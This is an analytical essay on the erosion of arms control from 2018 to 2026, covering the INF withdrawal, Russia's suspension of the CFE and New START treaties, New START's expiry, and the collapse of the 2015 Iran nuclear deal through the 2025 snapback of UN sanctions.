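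On 2 February the United States suspended the treaty, as international law allows after a material breach, and gave six months' notice under the treaty's own withdrawal clause. It notified Russia and the other former Soviet states that had taken on the treaty's obligations. Suspension freed the United States from the limits immediately, whereas in 2002 it had observed the ABM Treaty until the notice period ran out. Withdrawal did not depend on proving a breach, so it would remain valid even if someone later showed that Russia had been telling the truth. The United States kept the right to revoke its notice and said it would consider doing so if Russia complied.

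Putin suspended the treaty the same day and called this a mirror response. Russia's legal position was awkward because a state that has materially breached a treaty does not gain the right to suspend it when the injured party does. Russia therefore had to maintain that it had complied and that the United States was in breach. This made little practical difference, since nobody expected Russia to observe the treaty alone.

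Congress did not resist the withdrawal as some members had resisted leaving the ABM Treaty. In its defence act for 2019, it had already taken the view that Russia's breach entitled the United States to suspend the treaty. The House of Representatives had wanted to go further in 2017, with a provision to end the ban's force in American law once the President confirmed the violation, but the final act left this out. After Trump's announcement, a group of senators proposed to block money for new missiles until the administration named, among other things, an ally willing to host them. Their bill did not stop the withdrawal, which took effect on 2 August 2019. NATO issued a statement of support that day, according to the U.S. Department of War.

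### From a test in 2019 to the position in 2026

Sixteen days later, on 18 August, the United States test-fired a Tomahawk from land. It took much longer to send such weapons abroad. Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, lists the main movements, most of them for exercises:

- In September 2023 the US Navy took a launcher housed in a shipping container to the Danish island of Bornholm. The launcher is designed to be able to fire Tomahawks.
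- In 2024 the US Army took Typhon to the Philippines.
- In July 2025 soldiers with Typhon took part in exercises in Australia, and the Army's new hypersonic missile, Dark Eagle, made its first foreign deployment there.

Putin had responded in 2019 with a political commitment not to deploy missiles of the banned types in any region until American ones appeared there, and had invited the United States to do the same. NATO rejected the offer almost immediately because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In October 2020 Putin also offered mutual inspections. Americans could check that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and Russians could check the missile-defence launchers in Romania and Poland. In January 2022 the United States said it was willing to discuss limits on deployments, but it broke off its talks with Russia after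 the full-scale invasion of Ukraine that February.

On 4 August 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry announced that the conditions for the moratorium had disappeared, according to the state news agency TASS. The ministry cited the deployments in the Philippines and Australia. It also cited the American plan, announced in July 2024, to station Typhon and Dark Eagle in Germany from 2026 (Millennium Post's *Russia says it no longer will abide by its self-imposed moratorium* (2025)). Putin had threatened to end the moratorium when that plan was announced (Meduza's *Russia ends unilateral moratorium on deploying intermediate- and shorter-range missiles* (2025)).

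It is uncertain whether the moratorium ever restrained Russia. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Russia had four battalions of the 9M729 missile, and Ukraine says it recorded two launches in 2022. But Russia began using the missile regularly against Ukraine on 21 August 2025, seventeen days after it dropped the moratorium. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, took the news of those strikes as a sign that the moratorium had been real.

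Russia has also built the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range ballistic missile that it first fired at Ukraine in November 2024. Inquisitr's *Putin Pushes Nuclear Missiles to Europe's Edge* relays a Kremlin claim that Oreshnik missiles are on combat duty in Belarus, but it also quotes the exiled opposition leader Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, who described Russian missiles as still about to arrive.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon cancelled its plan to send Germany a long-range missile battalion of more than 500 soldiers, according to Slayton (2026), in *Pentagon cancels planned deployment of long-range missile unit to Germany*. The Irish Times' *US move on long-range missiles creates problems for Europe* (2026) attributes the decision to a quarrel between Trump and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, over the war in Iran. A later media report, relayed by ntv's *Streichen USA "Tomahawks" für Deutschland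 aus Rücksicht auf Moskau?* (2026), claimed that Pentagon officials were afraid of provoking Russia. Germany's request to buy Typhon launchers was not going well either, according to Höller (2026), in *German defense minister laments long-range strike ‘gap’ caused by planned US drawdown*. European governments are developing their own missiles, and those with the longest range should start to become available in the mid-2030s, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Striking reversal*, which adds that the American battalion could still go to another European country.

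No new limit is in sight. Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Could the treaty have been repaired?

Inspecting the disputed missile would probably not have been enough. Andrea Thompson, the State Department official responsible for arms control, objected that looking at a missile does not reveal how far it can fly. She was right about a missile displayed in its canister, but inspectors who could open the missile and measure its fuel tank and engine might have estimated the range quite well. However, the American government had already reached a conclusion about the range, and if inspectors had confirmed it, Russia would still have had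 several battalions of missiles to destroy. A tougher version of the Geneva trade would have been worth proposing, in which Russia destroyed the missile and the United States altered the launchers in Romania or opened them to regular inspection. Russia might well have refused, since it had spent about a decade developing the missile and would not answer questions about the tests from the fixed launcher.

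A wider treaty that included China had even less chance. China would have had to scrap most of its land-based missiles while the United States kept its ships and aircraft, and China later refused to join talks on long-range weapons as well. A regional limit was more realistic. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed in principle to clear Europe of these missiles and let each side keep 100 warheads elsewhere. A similar deal in 2019 would have left the United States free to deploy missiles in Asia. But mobile missiles could be moved back to Europe in a crisis, so the deal would have required the inspections that had stopped in 2001.

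In December 2017, the Trump administration adopted a strategy of placing economic penalties on organizations that had worked on the 9M729 and starting research on an American ground-launched missile, which the treaty allowed as long as nobody built or flew one. The United States would stop both if Russia complied. Trump announced the withdrawal ten months later, too soon for a fair test of the strategy. In the 1980s, four years passed between the arrival of American missiles in Europe and the signing of the treaty, and research on a conventional missile is a much weaker threat than 572 nuclear missiles.

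People who favoured leaving could argue that five years of complaints had achieved nothing and that the ban restricted only the side that obeyed it. James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, warned that leaving Russia's violation unanswered could undermine other arms-control agreements. China strengthened the case for leaving, because each year that the United States complied, it fell further behind China in these missiles, and no Russian concession could change that.

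But Mattis also said in 2017 that the 9M729 gave Russia no "significant military advantage". The United States could lawfully cover the same targets with missiles on ships and aircraft. While the treaty was in force, Russia also had to hide what it was doing, which probably kept the number of missiles down. Once the treaty ended, Russia could test and deploy such weapons openly.

Suspending the treaty without withdrawing would probably have served the United States better. It would have allowed the same tests and the same exercises in the Philippines and Australia, and Russia could still have returned to the treaty. The drawback is that a permanent American missile force in Asia would have been hard to reconcile with a treaty that might resume, and Russia could have forced the United States to choose between them by complying. After seven years this risk looks small, since Russia has shown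 no interest in giving up the 9M729 and American missiles have gone to Asia mainly for exercises. However, a suspended treaty probably would not have restrained Russia once it invaded Ukraine.

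## Russia suspends two treaties instead of leaving them, 2007–2026

Russia has twice suspended an arms-control treaty without giving notice of withdrawal at the same time. The United States, by contrast, suspended the INF Treaty and gave notice of withdrawal on the same day in 2019. In 2007 Russia suspended the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited tanks, aircraft and other non-nuclear weapons, and it left sixteen years later. In 2023 it suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and it was still a party when the treaty expired in February 2026. Both treaties allowed a party to withdraw if its supreme interests were at risk, but neither had a clause on suspension.

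### Equal limits for two alliances

The sixteen members of NATO and the six members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed the CFE Treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990. It limited the weapons that an army would need for a surprise attack. Between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, each of the two groups could have no more than:

- 20,000 tanks
- 20,000 artillery pieces
- 30,000 armoured combat vehicles
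- 6,800 combat aircraft
- 2,000 attack helicopters

No single country could have more than about a third of the parties' combined total. Regional limits also restricted the forces Russia could station on its "flanks", the northern and southern parts of its own territory. By the end of 1995 the parties had destroyed or converted more than 52,000 weapons, and inspectors had checked the work.

The balance between two alliances was out of date before the treaty entered into force in November 1992, because the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had both dissolved in 1991. The Pact's other members then joined NATO, and by 2004 the alliance included 22 of the treaty's 30 parties. Polish and Hungarian tanks still counted as part of the eastern group. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia had joined NATO without joining the treaty, so the treaty set no limit on the forces NATO could station in the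 Baltic states, on Russia's border.

The parties tried to adapt the treaty. In 1996 they relaxed the flank limits for Russia and Ukraine, and in 1999 they signed a new version that replaced the limits for each group with limits for each country. But NATO's members refused to ratify the new version until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as Russia had promised at the signing summit. Russia denied that ratification was connected to the withdrawals, and the new version never entered into force.

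### Sixteen years outside the CFE limits

On 14 July 2007 Putin announced that Russia would suspend the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 150 days, the same notice the treaty required for withdrawal. Russia complained that NATO members had not ratified the 1999 version of the treaty and that the United States planned bases in Romania and Bulgaria. It wanted NATO to ratify that version, cut its permitted weapons and bring in the four members that were outside the treaty. It also wanted to abolish the limits on Russian forces in the flank regions.

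Russia had a stronger argument from changed circumstances than Hungary had over the Danube dams. Equality between the two alliances was surely an essential basis of the states' consent to the treaty, and most former Warsaw Pact members had since joined NATO. But Russia kept observing the treaty for fifteen years after the Pact collapsed, and for eight years after the first former members joined NATO, so it may have lost the right to rely on the change.

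Withdrawal would have avoided this legal difficulty, since NATO's enlargement could plausibly count as an extraordinary event related to the treaty's subject. But suspension let Russia keep its seat on the treaty's commission in Vienna, where it hoped to negotiate a replacement, while the NATO members remained bound by their limits. Russia also stopped accepting inspections, so nobody could check whether it still observed its own limits.

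In November 2011, four years after Russia suspended the treaty, the United States and its allies responded in kind by no longer giving Russia treaty data, though they continued to exchange it with the other parties. In March 2015, a year after it annexed Crimea, Russia stopped attending the treaty's commission. Russia completed its withdrawal on 7 November 2023, during its full-scale war against Ukraine, another party to the treaty.

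NATO announced the same day that its members would suspend the treaty. By the end of 2025 every remaining party except Armenia and Azerbaijan had done so, including Ukraine, which also suspended the landmine ban that year. The White House defended the American suspension in terms close to Article 62, saying that Russia's exit and its war against Ukraine had fundamentally altered the circumstances on which the parties had based their consent. Russia had made a similar claim about New START nine months earlier, and the United States had rejected it. The American claim was better founded, because a treaty meant to balance forces in Europe makes little sense without the largest army on one side.

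### How New START worked

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010. It set three limits for each side:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers, counting each bomber as one warhead regardless of how many weapons it could carry
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers
- 800 missile launchers and bombers in total, whether deployed or not

Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers fairly well, but they cannot show how many warheads a missile carries. New START therefore combined several checks. Every six months each side gave the other a database of its forces that listed every missile and bomber by a unique identifying number. It also notified the other side when these weapons moved or changed status. Inspectors could make up to eighteen visits a year, ten of them to bases with deployed weapons, where they could choose a missile and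 count its warheads. A government that entered false figures in the database would have risked exposure at any visit. According to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a survey in the *American Journal of International Law*, the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications by February 2023.

### Inspections stop first

Russia and the United States agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, almost three years before Russia suspended the treaty. The United States ended its part of the pause in June 2022 and asked to inspect a site that August. Russia refused and temporarily exempted all its facilities from inspection. It argued that American travel and visa restrictions prevented its inspectors from flying to the United States. The treaty allowed temporary exemptions, but the United States answered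 that they were for particular problems at particular sites, and that nothing prevented Russian inspectors from coming. In November, Russia called off a meeting of the treaty's commission four days before it was due to begin.

In January 2023 the US State Department told Congress that Russia was violating New START by refusing inspections and by not meeting in the treaty's commission. It did not accuse Russia of exceeding the treaty's warhead limit. On 21 February Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty but not withdrawing from it. Bugos (2023), in *Russia Suspends New START*, reported that Russia would not resume treaty activities until the United States ended its support for Ukraine. Heather Williams, a nuclear specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thought Russia was probably using the treaty to pressure the United States over Ukraine.

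### Had circumstances fundamentally changed?

The Russian Foreign Ministry gave its legal reasons on the day of the speech. New START's preamble refers to mutual trust, cooperation and "indivisible security", the idea that no state should seek safety at another's expense. The ministry said the treaty could not have been signed without these principles. It argued that the United States had abandoned them by seeking Russia's "strategic defeat", and that this was a fundamental change of circumstances.

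In *Sealing Pandora's Box*, a student note in the *Georgetown Journal of International Law*, Johnson treats the suspension as a violation and notes that the treaty does not provide for it. Article 62 could still have justified the suspension, but Russia's claim does not meet the article's conditions.

Good relations were probably not an essential basis of New START. The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range weapons in 1972, when they were openly rivals. As Johnson notes, they also observed the limits of SALT II, a 1979 treaty that never entered into force, for years after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. He quotes John Kerry, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee when it considered New START, as saying that the treaty let each side plan from reliable data instead of guesses. Such data is more useful to hostile governments than to friendly ones.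 Relations were also already poor when Russia agreed to extend New START in February 2021, seven years after it annexed Crimea.

The change must also radically transform what a party still has to do. Russia undermined its own case by promising to observe the numerical limits for the rest of the treaty's term. It could hardly argue that its main obligation had radically changed while volunteering to carry it out.

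Russia's argument about inspections is harder to dismiss. The ministry said that Ukraine, with American help, had attacked Russian bases covered by the treaty, and called it cynical of Washington to demand access to them. A government might reasonably hesitate to admit military inspectors from a country that is helping its enemy strike the same bases. This could justify postponing some visits, but not withholding data or refusing to meet in the commission. Russia had also created the danger by invading Ukraine. The invasion counts against Russia under Article 62 because it breached the UN Charter's ban on aggression, an obligation Russia owes to every UN member, including the United States.

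Russia also accused the United States of a material breach. The United States had converted 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52 bombers so they could no longer carry nuclear weapons, and had stopped counting them. Russia said it could not verify the conversions. If Russia was right, the United States had almost 900 launchers and bombers against a limit of 800. The complaint was serious and gave Russia a better legal basis for suspension than changed circumstances did. But the ministry said it had raised the issue many times, and Russia still extended the treaty in 2021 without settling it. That weakened Russia's right to treat the same conversions as grounds for suspension two years later.

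### The American reply

The United States called the suspension legally invalid and said that Russia remained bound by the treaty. In May 2023, some Republican senators introduced a bill to withdraw from it. Two former State Department officials, Marshall Brown and Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators, disagreed. They did not think that Russia's suspension was an extraordinary event jeopardizing American supreme interests. NIPP (2023), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank critical of the treaty, called this curious, because the Obama administration had urged the Senate in 2010 to approve the treaty quickly, arguing that a lack of inspections was dangerous. But the two positions are compatible, because withdrawing would not have restored inspections and would also have removed the treaty's limits.

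President Biden's administration responded to Russia's violations of New START with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break an obligation but that international law permits in response to another state's breach. They must be proportionate, be reversible as far as possible, and aim to bring the other state back into compliance. The US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists four. The United States withheld its database update in March 2023. From 1 June it also withheld most notifications, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and stopped sharing flight data from missile tests. It continued to observe the treaty's limits as a legal obligation and offered to reverse all four steps if Russia complied.

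Unlike the INF dispute, this one did not involve a banned weapon. The United States had no evidence that Russia was exceeding the main limits and had good reason to keep them in force.

### Limits without verification

Russia's suspension left the following parts of the system in place:

| Measure | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical limits | Promised to observe them | Continued to observe them |
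| Inspections | Refused from August 2022 | Blocked from June 2023 |
| Database updates | Stopped in March 2023 | Stopped in March 2023 |
| Notifications of movements and changes | Stopped in February 2023 | Stopped in June 2023 |
| Notices of missile launches | Continued under a 1988 agreement | Continued under the same agreement |

Russia nearly stopped giving notice of its missile launches too. *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* (Isachenkov, 2023) reported on 29 March that a senior Russian diplomat had said the notices would stop, although the Foreign Ministry had promised in February to continue them. The diplomat reversed himself the next day.

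Both sides had an interest in keeping the limits. In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 warheads on 540 deployed missiles and bombers, one warhead below the limit. The United States voluntarily reported 1,419 warheads on 662 deployed missiles and bombers in March 2023. With fewer warheads on more missiles and bombers, it probably had more room than Russia to add warheads quickly if the limits ended. By suspending the treaty but keeping to its limits, Russia could avoid a race to add warheads and still deny the United States inspections.

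But the promise soon became hard to check. In its report on 2023, the State Department said it could not verify that Russia was still within the limit of 1,550. A year later it told Congress that Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number during parts of 2024. It was confident there had been no large increase, which satellites and other intelligence would probably have detected, but inspectors might have been able to determine whether there had been a small one.

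The Fordham International Law Journal's *Treaties in Limbo* points out that the drafters of the Vienna Convention saw suspension as exceptional and temporary, but did not limit its length or say what happens if it stops a treaty's central mechanisms from working. The article suggests that future treaties set a time limit on suspension and keep some basic verification going during a dispute. The second idea is more promising, because a time limit would force a state to choose between resuming and leaving, and Russia might well have left. Verification could continue in a reduced form, for example with data exchanges but no visits to bases near a war. Russia would still have had to agree to this in 2023, but its argument about attacks on its bases would not have justified a refusal.

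### A revoked ratification

In 2023 Russia also loosened its commitment to the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, without suspending the treaty or withdrawing from it. Russia had ratified the treaty in 2000, while the United States had signed but never ratified it. In the speech in which he suspended New START, Putin said that Russia had to be ready to test if the United States did, according to RFE/RL's *West Warns Of Instability As Putin Suspends Russian Participation In Nuclear Treaty* (2023). That November he signed a law revoking the ratification, which put Russia in the same position as the United States. Because the test ban has never entered into force, Russia did not have to give six months' notice or name extraordinary events. It remains a signatory, and a signatory must not defeat a treaty's purpose unless it has made clear that it does not intend to join. A test explosion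 would plainly defeat the test ban's purpose, so the revocation gave Russia little new freedom in law. However, it made the treaty's entry into force even less likely, since Russia is one of 44 states that must ratify first, and it removed one political obstacle to a future test.

### New START expires

The United States and Russia used New START's one permitted extension in 2021, so the treaty would end on 5 February 2026 and they would need a new one to keep binding limits. The Biden administration proposed talks on a successor, but Russia rejected the proposal in December 2023 because of the conflict over Ukraine.

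In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year if the United States did the same. This would have been a political commitment without inspections. President Trump did not accept. In January 2026 he told *The New York Times* that China should be part of any extension, the Associated Press reported. The day before the treaty expired, the Russian Foreign Ministry said neither side was bound any longer by the treaty or related declarations, and both were free to choose their next steps. It made no new promise to keep the limits, though a Kremlin adviser said Russia would act responsibly.

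Johnson counts more than eight years in which Washington and Moscow had previously observed arms limits without a treaty in force. In 1977 President Carter announced that the United States would keep to an expiring agreement on missile launchers if the Soviet Union did, and the Soviet Union agreed. Both then observed the SALT II limits until 1986, when President Reagan abandoned them because of Soviet violations. They also kept to the limits of the 1991 START treaty between its expiry in December 2009 and the signing of New START four months later.

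Johnson concludes that the United States should keep to the New START limits after 2026, even alone, unless Russia gains a significant military advantage by exceeding them. He argues that this would avoid an expensive arms race and make later agreements easier, and that 1,550 warheads are enough to deter both Russia and China. But the governments were not negotiating a new treaty in 2026, unlike in 1977 and 2009, when they were already doing so and each therefore expected its restraint to be brief. The Pentagon had also warned in 2022 that the United States would face two major nuclear rivals for the first time by the 2030s. Officials who think it needs a larger arsenal for that reason had little interest in another year of limits.

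Still, the United States would have given up little by accepting Putin's offer. A year is short compared with the time needed to enlarge an arsenal substantially, and the government could have used it to plan and negotiate. The main objection is that nobody could have verified Russia's warhead numbers, but nobody could verify them after the offer lapsed either.

Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a new agreement. If such a deal existed, it did not lead to a new agreement. Six months after New START expired, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two governments were not discussing the subject and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

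### Have the arsenals grown?

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that Russia had 1,796 deployed warheads in January 2026, up from 1,588 in 2022, according to Tiền Phong's *Nga mở rộng kho vũ khí hạt nhân*. Fakti.bg's *Russia increases the number of nuclear warheads ready for launch* reports that the number of deployed American warheads stayed at about 1,770.

Both figures are well above 1,550, but this does not show that either country broke the limit, because SIPRI counts the weapons kept ready for bombers, while the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. The United States could therefore declare 1,419 warheads in 2023 without contradicting an estimate about 350 higher.

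The breakdown of the Russian figure is more worrying. SIPRI puts 892 warheads on Russia's land-based missiles and 704 on its submarines, which makes 1,596 without counting bombers. If that is right, Russia was 46 warheads over the limit of 1,550 in January 2026, while the treaty was still in force. But outside analysts have to assume how many warheads each missile carries, so they can't be sure of such a small excess. The estimates do suggest that Russia was adding warheads while it had promised to observe the limits. They don't show what either country has done since the treaty expired.

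### Which countries should the next treaty limit?

The United States wants China in the next treaty, and Russia wants the British and French arsenals to count. China has refused because its forces are much smaller. It has about 620 warheads, of which SIPRI considers only 34 deployed, although the Pentagon expects the total to exceed 1,000 by 2030. China could accept New START's limits today without removing any warheads, but those limits would let it deploy over forty times as many as it does now, which would do little to reassure the United States. A lower limit for China would formalize its inferiority, as the 5:5:3 ratio did for Japan. A promise to exchange data or announce missile launches would be easier to obtain than either limit, because it would not rank China's forces against those of other countries.

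Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026 but did not resolve this. Trump has called for a "modernized" agreement that includes China, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*. Reuters reported that Putin acknowledged the three leaders' joint declaration set no ambitious goals.

A month earlier, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov had called the absence of a treaty "extremely dangerous" and urged that negotiations start soon. He also repeated that Russia could not ignore British and French weapons, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. France made that demand harder to meet in March 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron announced that it would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing the number of its warheads.

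## The United States and Iran abandon the 2015 nuclear deal, 2018–2026

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was a political commitment, like the one Putin last offered the United States to replace New START. In May 2018 a new president, Donald Trump, withdrew the United States from the deal, although inspectors had found Iran keeping to its main limits. Iran then abandoned those limits in stages. By the end of 2026, after two wars, Iranian politicians were openly debating whether to leave the NPT.

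### A promise with a resolution behind it

Iran agreed the deal in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and in return the others lifted sanctions. The State Department later told Congress that the text was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement and that nobody had signed it. President Obama had little hope of winning the two-thirds of the Senate needed for a treaty. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen".

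The UN Security Council gave part of the deal legal force through Resolution 2231, which it adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015. The Council endorsed the deal and agreed to end six earlier resolutions on Iran once inspectors confirmed Iran's first steps, which they did in January 2016. Its decisions on UN sanctions were binding, but it only "called upon" states to support the deal, which most lawyers read as less than an order.

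Iran's main limits concerned enrichment, which uses centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent, most power-reactor fuel 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons-grade uranium about 90 per cent. Iran agreed to:

- enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest model, the IR-1, for ten years
- enrich to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years
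- hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, for 15 years (about 203 kg of uranium)
- stop enriching at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, for 15 years
- remove the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak, which could have made plutonium for bombs

Inspectors could also monitor centrifuge production for 20 years and uranium mines and mills for 25.

### A year's warning

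The American negotiators designed these limits around breakout time, which here meant the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, they estimated it at two to three months. They wanted at least a year, so that other governments could detect a violation and respond before Iran had the material.

A rough calculation shows how the limits achieved this. Enrichment effort is measured in separative work units (SWU), and an IR-1 centrifuge does about 0.8 SWU a year. One bomb takes about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. Producing that from natural uranium takes roughly 4,700 SWU, but starting from uranium at 3.5 per cent takes only about 1,500, because most of the work goes into reaching 3.5 per cent. Before the deal, Iran had several tonnes of uranium at that level and about 10,000 centrifuges running, which could do 8,000 SWU a year, so it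 could have made enough material for a bomb in a little over two months.

Under the deal, 203 kg of low-enriched uranium would have supplied only about a quarter of the material for a bomb. Iran would have had to enrich natural uranium for the rest, bringing the total work to about 3,900 separative work units (SWU). Its 5,060 centrifuges could do about 4,000 SWU a year, so this would have taken almost 12 months. On these figures, the stockpile cap lengthened that time slightly more than the cut in centrifuges did, because the cap multiplied the work by 2.6 while the cut halved the speed.

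Breakout time leaves out the months or years needed to turn the uranium into a usable weapon. It also assumes that Iran would use plants the inspectors know about. The one-year warning would not have lasted, because Iran could have installed better centrifuges as the limits expired. Obama said in April 2015 that by about the thirteenth year the breakout time might have shrunk almost to zero.

### The American exit

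President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States would leave the deal. The deal had no withdrawal clause, so he did not have to give notice or identify an extraordinary event. It did have a dispute procedure, which would have taken about five weeks, but he did not use it. His officials restored sanctions in two stages, after 90 and 180 days, to give companies time to wind down business with Iran. Since Obama had never submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty, the old argument over who may end a treaty hardly arose.

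IAEA inspectors had not found Iran in breach of the deal. They had repeatedly verified that it was keeping to the enrichment limits, and the only excess they had reported was in 2016, when Iran twice went slightly over its 130-tonne limit on heavy water, a reactor material. Trump's own administration certified Iran's compliance twice in 2017, and Defence Secretary Mattis told the Senate that October that staying in the deal was in the national interest. The most important change since 2015 was the election of Trump, who had promised during his campaign to dismantle the deal.

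The administration's best argument was that the limits would expire. Critics replied that leaving would end them immediately, whereas the deal would have kept the caps on enrichment and the stockpile until January 2031. The administration took the risk because it expected sanctions to force Iran into a stricter and more permanent deal before it got close to a bomb, but the sanctions failed to do so.

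Trump also complained that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad, and that lifting sanctions helped pay for both. Supporters of the deal accepted that it was narrow but argued that a hostile Iran would be more dangerous with a nuclear weapon. They doubted that Russia and China would have helped enforce a wider agreement.

The third complaint was that Iran had lied. A week before the exit, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, displayed files that Israeli agents had taken from a Tehran warehouse. The files described a nuclear weapons programme that Iran had always denied. Critics said this was already known, because the IAEA had concluded in 2015 that Iran ran an organized weapons effort until 2003. They were only partly right, since inspectors later found traces of undeclared uranium at sites linked to that work. But that discovery was a reason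 to press for more inspections, and the exit made Iran less willing to accept them.

Iran could not sue over the nuclear deal itself, so it took the United States to the International Court of Justice under a 1955 treaty of friendship, which mainly covered trade and consular relations. On 3 October 2018 the Court ordered the United States to let goods such as medicine, food and aircraft parts through to Iran. The same day, the United States announced that it would end the treaty. This required a year's notice, whereas the United States had left the nuclear deal without any formal notice period.

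### Iran's stepwise response

Iran kept to the limits for another year while the European governments tried to preserve its trade. They had little success, because foreign companies feared losing access to the American market. In May 2019 President Hassan Rouhani announced that Iran would begin to reduce its compliance.

| Date | What Iran did | Limit in the deal |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded the stockpile cap and enriched to about 4.5 per cent | 300 kg of gas, 3.67 per cent |
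| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow | None there for 15 years |
| January 2020 | Dropped the limit on the number of centrifuges | 5,060 |
| January 2021 | Enriched to 20 per cent | 3.67 per cent |
| February 2021 | Stopped the additional inspections | Broad access and monitoring |
| April 2021 | Enriched to 60 per cent | 3.67 per cent |

Iran took the January 2020 step two days after an American strike killed General Qassem Soleimani, but it still accepted IAEA inspections (Evans 2021, *Going, Going, Gone?*). Its 2021 steps followed a law that parliament passed after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist. Days after sabotage at Natanz, its main enrichment plant, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

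Iran said the deal's own text permitted all this. Paragraph 26 recorded Iran's statement that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". Paragraph 36 gave any participant a similar right if the dispute procedure failed to resolve a case of significant non-performance. Iran said it had formally raised its complaint in 2018. Britain, France and Germany denied that Iran had properly completed the procedure, and in January 2020 they began their own complaint against Iran.

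Iran had the better argument in 2019. The United States had openly stopped meeting its commitments, the deal provided for that situation, and Iran's first steps were small and easy to reverse. Paragraph 26 does not limit how far Iran could go, so the later steps may have been allowed too, but they are hard to defend as a way to save the deal. Iran had no convincing civilian need for uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and its engineers gained experience with advanced centrifuges that no later agreement could undo.

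President Biden tried to restore the deal in talks that began in April 2021. Iran wanted a guarantee that the next president would not leave again, which Biden could not give, and the talks stalled in 2022. In 2024, American officials estimated the breakout time, which is how long Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, at one or two weeks. By June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, according to the inspectors' last figures. That would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Going from 60 to 90 per cent takes only about 60 separative work units (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment effort, per bomb.

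### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in "non-compliance" with its safeguards obligations (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). The finding concerned the traces of undeclared uranium that Iran had failed to explain, so it rested on the NPT, not the 2015 deal. Israel attacked Iran the next day. On 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. A ceasefire began two days later.

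The strikes badly damaged the plants, and afterward nobody outside Iran knew for sure where the enriched uranium was. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. It later let inspectors visit some undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power reactor, but not the bombed ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

### How snapback works

The negotiators of the 2015 deal expected Russia or China to veto new sanctions if Iran cheated, so they wrote a mechanism into Resolution 2231 that turned the veto around:

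1. A state participating in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is significant non-performance by another participant.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the old sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. If the resolution fails, the six earlier resolutions come back into force automatically.

The sanctions return unless the Council votes to keep them lifted, so a veto by the complaining state, or by a permanent member that supports it, restores them. Russia and China could not stop this. The mechanism was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

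The United States tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2020, more than two years after leaving the deal. It argued that it still could because Security Council Resolution 2231 listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, including Britain and France, and the Council did not act on the American notice. The United States declared the sanctions restored anyway, but almost no one enforced them, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in 2021. By leaving the deal, the United States had given up its best means of punishing Iran for breaking the nuclear limits.

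Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. They offered to postpone the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but found Iran's response inadequate. On 19 September a Council resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four votes, five short of the nine required, so it failed without a veto. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes. The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September (midnight GMT).

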